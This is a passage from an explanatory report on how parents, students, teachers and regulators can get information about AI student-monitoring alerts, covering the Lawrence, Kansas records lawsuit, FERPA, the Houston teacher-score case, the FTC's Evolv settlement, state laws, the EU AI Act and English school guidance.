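The district's main defense was that the students were using the records law to get around a pause in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its evidence. Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected this defense on April 8, 2026. She found that discovery was not paused when the students sent their requests and that the district had broken the records law.

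The same ruling narrowed the lawsuit. Vratil dismissed the graduates' requests for a court order against the scanning, because the district no longer monitors them, and removed the school board and two administrators as defendants. But she didn't accept that changing vendors had ended the dispute. She wrote that, apart from the switch, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (quoted in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). The claims about free speech and illegal searches therefore continue against the district.

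Vratil gave the district until April 13 to describe its searches, say when the records would be available and justify anything it withheld, all at no cost to the students. The district asked for more time. She refused, noting that it had apparently done nothing about the requests for five months, and said she had "no sympathy" if its staff had to work over the weekend.

The district then missed the deadline by a day. It had found nearly 27,000 items that might be relevant and had spent about 33 hours reviewing 3,500 documents. At that pace, reviewing all of them would take about 255 hours, so the request was a heavy burden. The district sent about 1,800 documents. It had stamped every one "Confidential" and asked that they not be shared, although no court had restricted them, according to The Budget's *Lawrence USD 497 stamps public records confidential* (2026). Some still contained students'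 email addresses, which the district should have removed.

At a hearing on April 23, the superintendent, Jeanice Swift, said the district had been worried about students' privacy, the size of the requests and the lawsuit. These worries were reasonable, but the law lets an agency black out private details or argue that a request is too burdensome, and the district had done neither in time. On June 1, Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". She ordered weekly progress reports starting June 12, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*.

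On July 27, she set the district's payment at $112,425 in lawyers' fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*. That is almost nine times what the district had wanted to charge for the records. The lawsuit was still going on at the end of September, Schneider reported, with a jury trial scheduled for January 2027.

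### What the Lawrence records can and can't show

The requested records could show who chose ManagedMethods, why, and which kinds of content the district set it to flag. They are much less likely to show a threshold or an error rate, because a records law generally covers only documents that an agency already has. If nobody at the district counted the missed cases, there is no document to request. Many states also exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

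The lawsuit could uncover more, since lawyers can demand evidence from the district through discovery and subpoena a vendor. But courts often require the lawyers to keep a company's technical secrets confidential, so the public may learn little.

Even with lawyers, the students waited 166 days after the invoices for their first batch of documents. Others in Kansas may find it easier, because the legislature changed the law in July 2025 to reduce the cost of requests, according to The Sentinel's *Kansas Attorney General releases new guidance on KOMA, KORA changes* (2026). The Kansas Attorney General can also enforce the law, and the office's *Enforcement Actions* lists a 2026 case against another school district, Goddard, over unreasonable fees.

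A victory at trial might stop the scanning without revealing how it works. The district argues that students can't expect privacy on platforms the school owns. It also says a federal law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, permitted and "perhaps even required" the monitoring, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. The claim that the act required it is weak. The act makes schools that receive certain federal funds monitor what minors do online, but it also states that it doesn't require anyone to track an identifiable user's internet use.

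The district also argues that students were free to use Microsoft 365, which it provided without either monitoring product. This helps its case on privacy but weakens its case on safety, because a student could hide a plan from the monitoring by writing it in Word.

The constitutional question is open. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) contrasts two cases. One upheld a search of emails on a school's servers because students had been told about it, and the other recognized a student's privacy in personal social media messages. Documents in a school account that a student uses at home, late at night, fall between the two.

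### What parents can inspect and correct

Parents have a more direct way to see the records. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets them inspect their child's education records and ask for corrections. These rights pass to the student at 18. A school has up to 45 days to grant access.

This covers an alert only if the alert counts as an education record. The federal rules in eCFR's *What definitions apply to these regulations?* define an education record as one that relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or "a party acting for" it. An alert names a student, and a vendor that stores it for the school seems to count as such a party. The U.S. Department of Education's *What is an education record?* gives discipline files, school health records and email as examples.

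Legal writers have come to different conclusions. Collins, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The Privacy and Equity Implications of Using Self-Harm Monitoring Technologies*, a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, think the law would "very likely" let parents inspect what a school collects and keeps through self-harm monitoring. Haston (2019), in *Keeping It off the Record*, argues that reports on students' public social media posts are probably not education records, because nobody expects an administrator to save them and they resemble the private notes and police records that the law excludes.

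Haston's argument is weaker for the products that most schools use now. GoGuardian Beacon's log of staff responses, for example, looks a lot like a maintained record. But the exclusions still apply to a counselor's private notes, if kept only as a memory aid and shown to nobody, and to records that a school's own law enforcement unit creates and keeps for law enforcement purposes. A parent may therefore be able to see an alert sent to the counselor but not the file a school police officer opened about it.

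In the earlier example of the ninth-grader's short story, parents who made a FERPA request might get the flagged scene, the label "violence toward others" and the assistant principal's entry. They would get the 0.62 score only if someone had kept it with the student's record. FERPA gives them no right to the threshold, the model or the 40 similar alerts, because these aren't about this student.

Parents who think a record is inaccurate or misleading can ask the school to change it, under the rules in eCFR's *What Are the Procedures for Amending Education Records?* If the school refuses, they can have a hearing, and if they lose, they can add a statement of disagreement, which the school must keep with the record. This procedure could be very useful to a student whose file says "possible threat" without mentioning that the text was homework. But it is meant for errors in what a record says,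 and a school could truthfully reply that the software did flag the text.

FERPA also helps only parents who know there is something to ask for. Schools must tell parents about their rights every year, but the law doesn't require them to report each alert, and vendors may delete flagged items that they don't treat as incidents. Parents can't sue over a violation, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that FERPA gives individuals no right to do so. They have to complain to the Department of Education instead.

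The right to inspect records does not include a right to refuse monitoring. When a parent in Lawrence tried to opt a son out, district officials said they didn't permit it, according to Lindemyer (2026). Some vendors offer parents more than the law requires. Bark has a portal that sends parents alerts after hours, but the school decides whether to turn it on (Bark, 2026).

### The Houston teachers and their secret scores

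Students facing punishment can also argue from the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes something important away. The closest precedent concerns teachers. Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a score meant to measure how much they had improved their students' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. The district could dismiss teachers for low scores.

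The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, let the due process claim go to trial. Teachers could not check their own scores because they didn't have the equations, computer code or assumptions behind them. The district didn't check the scores either. Even a proven mistake was hard to fix, since recalculating one teacher's score could change everybody else's.

Smith did not order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret formula that people can't challenge, the remedy is to stop the agency from using it that way, and the company can keep the formula secret. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

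Students have a similar protected interest. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that before even a short suspension, a public school must normally tell students what they are accused of, explain the evidence if they deny it, and hear their side. A school can remove a dangerous student first, but must then hold the hearing as soon as practicable. The family of the student in Marana, Arizona, claims the principal suspended him over a deleted joke without speaking to him. If that is true, the student has a due process argument that doesn't depend on the software.

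The reasoning in the Houston case is harder to apply to most alerts. A Houston teacher had only a number to dispute, whereas a suspended student can usually see the message and explain it. A court might well decide that the student doesn't need the model's code to explain the message. An alert also doesn't suspend anyone, and the school would say that a principal read the words and made the decision.

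The reasoning fits much better when the student can't examine the evidence. The Lawrence photographers had to answer an accusation about pictures that neither they nor the administrators could open. If a school treated a student as dangerous because of a "High Risk" rating, that student would also be in much the same position as the teachers, especially if the school couldn't say how the vendor had weighed the flags. The student would still have to show that the rating led to something serious, such as a suspension. Extra attention from a counselor probably wouldn't count.

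The Houston decision came from a trial court and the case ended in a settlement, so other judges don't have to follow it. Students who won on the same grounds might get the school to stop relying on a secret score, but they would not see the model.

### What schools gained from the Evolv case

Regulators can demand evidence that customers never get. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive business practices, brought a case against Evolv Technologies. Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to look for weapons. More than 800 schools in 40 states had them. Evolv had advertised that the scanners could tell weapons from harmless personal items.

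The commission alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and stopped students over laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student. According to the complaint, the school then raised the sensitivity, and half of the alarms were false. The case put that one school's false-alarm rate on the public record.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement bars the company from making unsupported claims about how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they give false alarms, and how they compare with metal detectors. Some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 also gained the right to cancel them. The settlement did not give schools a refund for past use or require Evolv to publish error rates.

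The case is still a useful precedent for text scanners, because the same law covers their advertising. A company that advertises fewer than 1% false positives, as Gaggle does, needs a reasonable basis for the figure, and the commission could ask to see it. It could also ask what supports GoGuardian's estimate that Beacon has saved 18,623 students from physical harm. Neither request would mean that the claims are false. But only the commission can enforce this federal law, so a district that doubts a claim can send a complaint, which the commission may not pursue.

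The commission used to have another basis for acting. Nearly 400 education technology companies had signed a voluntary student privacy pledge by 2019, and Haston notes that the commission could act against those that broke it. The Future of Privacy Forum retired the pledge in 2025, according to EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025). GoGuardian, which had signed the pledge, said this would not change its practices.

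### Civil rights and state monitoring laws

Civil rights laws could in principle give access to error rates for different groups of students, which are the hardest figures to get. One bars schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin, and the Department of Education can demand records from a district when it investigates a complaint. Collins and colleagues thought this law might apply if a system flagged minority students disproportionately.

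That route has become much narrower. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private individuals have been able to sue under this law only for intentional discrimination, so only the government could act against software that merely makes more mistakes about one group. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, and in December the Justice Department repealed the part of its rules that covered them. A family would now probably need evidence that someone meant to treat students differently, which an error rate can't provide.

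Disability law may be more promising. It protects people whom others regard as having an impairment, even if they don't have one. Collins and colleagues argue that a school that flags a student as a suicide risk is treating the student as having a mental health disability, so it must not discriminate against them. A court might not accept that an automated flag alone shows what the school believes. The argument is stronger once staff have acted on the flag, for example by keeping a student home until a doctor signs a form.

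Collins and colleagues also suggest that the law against sex discrimination in schools could apply when monitoring exposes a student's sexual orientation. But they overstate the support for this, because the 2020 Supreme Court ruling they cite, *Bostock*, was about employment, and how far it applies to schools is disputed.

State laws are more specific but vary a lot. California passed one after the Glendale district hired Geo Listening to follow students' posts. According to Haston, a district that collects information from students' social media must notify families first, let students see the information and correct or delete it, and destroy it within a year after the student leaves or turns 18. The law counts messages as social media but exempts services used exclusively for educational purposes. A school email account that students also use to chat with friends might or might not be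 exempt.

Minnesota went further in 2022 by restricting the monitoring of school-issued devices. A school or vendor may look at a student's activity to respond to a threat to life or safety, but it must tell the family within 72 hours what it accessed and what the threat was, unless the notice would itself be dangerous. Parents therefore learn that there is something to ask about, which solves the main problem with FERPA. The families of many wrongly flagged students would also have learned of the mistake under this rule. Neither state's law gives anyone access to the model.

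### The European Union's list of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some uses of AI in schools much more strictly than American law does. It classes four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school or course
- grading students' work or steering their learning
- deciding what level of education someone should receive
- watching for cheating during tests

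Scanning messages for signs of suicide or violence isn't on the list, so, oddly, software that looks for a hidden phone in an exam faces stricter rules than software that can lead to a police visit. Legislators may not have thought much about message scanning, because it is far less common in European schools.

For systems on the list, the act requires much of what American reviewers lack. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stay aware of automation bias. A school using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask the school for a clear explanation of the part the system played.

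The act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027. The date hardly matters for message scanners because the duties don't cover them.

Since February 2, 2025, the act has also banned systems that infer students' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover a camera that claimed to spot bored students, but not software that infers emotion from an essay, because text isn't biometric data. Since the same date, organizations that use AI have had a duty to see that their staff know enough about it, even if the system isn't high-risk.

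European data protection law may matter more for alerts. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. If a school called the police after nearly every high-priority alert, the alerts might therefore count as automated decisions, though the school would probably argue that its staff make the decisions. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data, and that when a company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's right to information. Nobody appears to have tested either ruling on a school alert.

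### England's duties on filtering and monitoring

England expects schools to monitor, which is almost the opposite of the approach in the Lawrence lawsuit. The government's statutory guidance, *Keeping children safe in education*, says governing bodies should make sure their school has appropriate filtering and monitoring and review how well they work. Since 2023, it has given lead responsibility for this to the designated safeguarding lead, the senior member of staff in charge of child protection. All staff should receive training that covers their part in it.

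The Department for Education lets schools choose how to monitor according to their risks, and it accepts staff watching screens during lessons as an alternative to software that reads everything.

The department's standards ask teachers to report problems with the system as well as with pupils. Teachers should report if the software fails, if it restricts teaching unreasonably, if they notice misspellings that get around it, or if they are about to teach a topic that could produce unusual activity in the logs. A history teacher starting a unit on the Holocaust could therefore warn the safeguarding lead before the searches begin, which would prevent some false alarms without anyone having to see the model.

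English families can also ask a school for the personal data it holds about a pupil. The school normally has a month to respond and can withhold information that might cause serious harm. Like the roughly comparable right under FERPA, this covers only one pupil's data, not how often the system is wrong about others.

### What a teacher can use

Parents have the best access to individual alerts, and regulators to a vendor's evidence. Journalists can get purchase records and sometimes lists of alerts, but they have to wait for them. Teachers who want to know whether to trust an alert have few access rights of their own.

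| Route | Who can start it | What a teacher can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Public records request | Usually anyone, including teachers | Contracts, settings and any totals the district keeps |
| FERPA | Parents, and students from 18 | A student's alert, if the school chooses to share it |
| Due process claim | The person punished | Nothing directly, unless the teacher is that person |
| Federal Trade Commission | The commission, though anyone can complain | Published findings about a vendor's claims |
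| EU AI Act | Regulators and affected people | Training, and for listed systems the authority to overrule |
| English guidance | Schools and their governing bodies | Training and a recognized way to report faults |

FERPA allows a school to show a student's records to staff who have a legitimate educational interest in them, without the parents' consent. The English teacher who assigned the short story would very likely qualify. But the law permits this sharing without requiring it, so a principal can still refuse. The teacher could also encourage the parents to request the record, though the district might disapprove.

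The Houston case worked for teachers because the scores threatened their own jobs and a union paid for the lawsuit. A union could also bargain over alerts, for instance by asking that no teacher be disciplined for questioning one. Kansas law already protects journalism advisers who support their students, but a math teacher who publicly criticizes the software has no special protection.

For most American teachers, a narrow records request is probably the most practical formal step. It could ask for records the district probably has, such as the alert categories it has switched on, its written procedure for responding, and last year's alerts counted by category and outcome, without names. The district would have far less to search than the 27,000 items in Lawrence. If it replies that it has no count of outcomes, the teacher has learned that nobody there is checking how often the alerts are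 right, and can take that answer to the school board.
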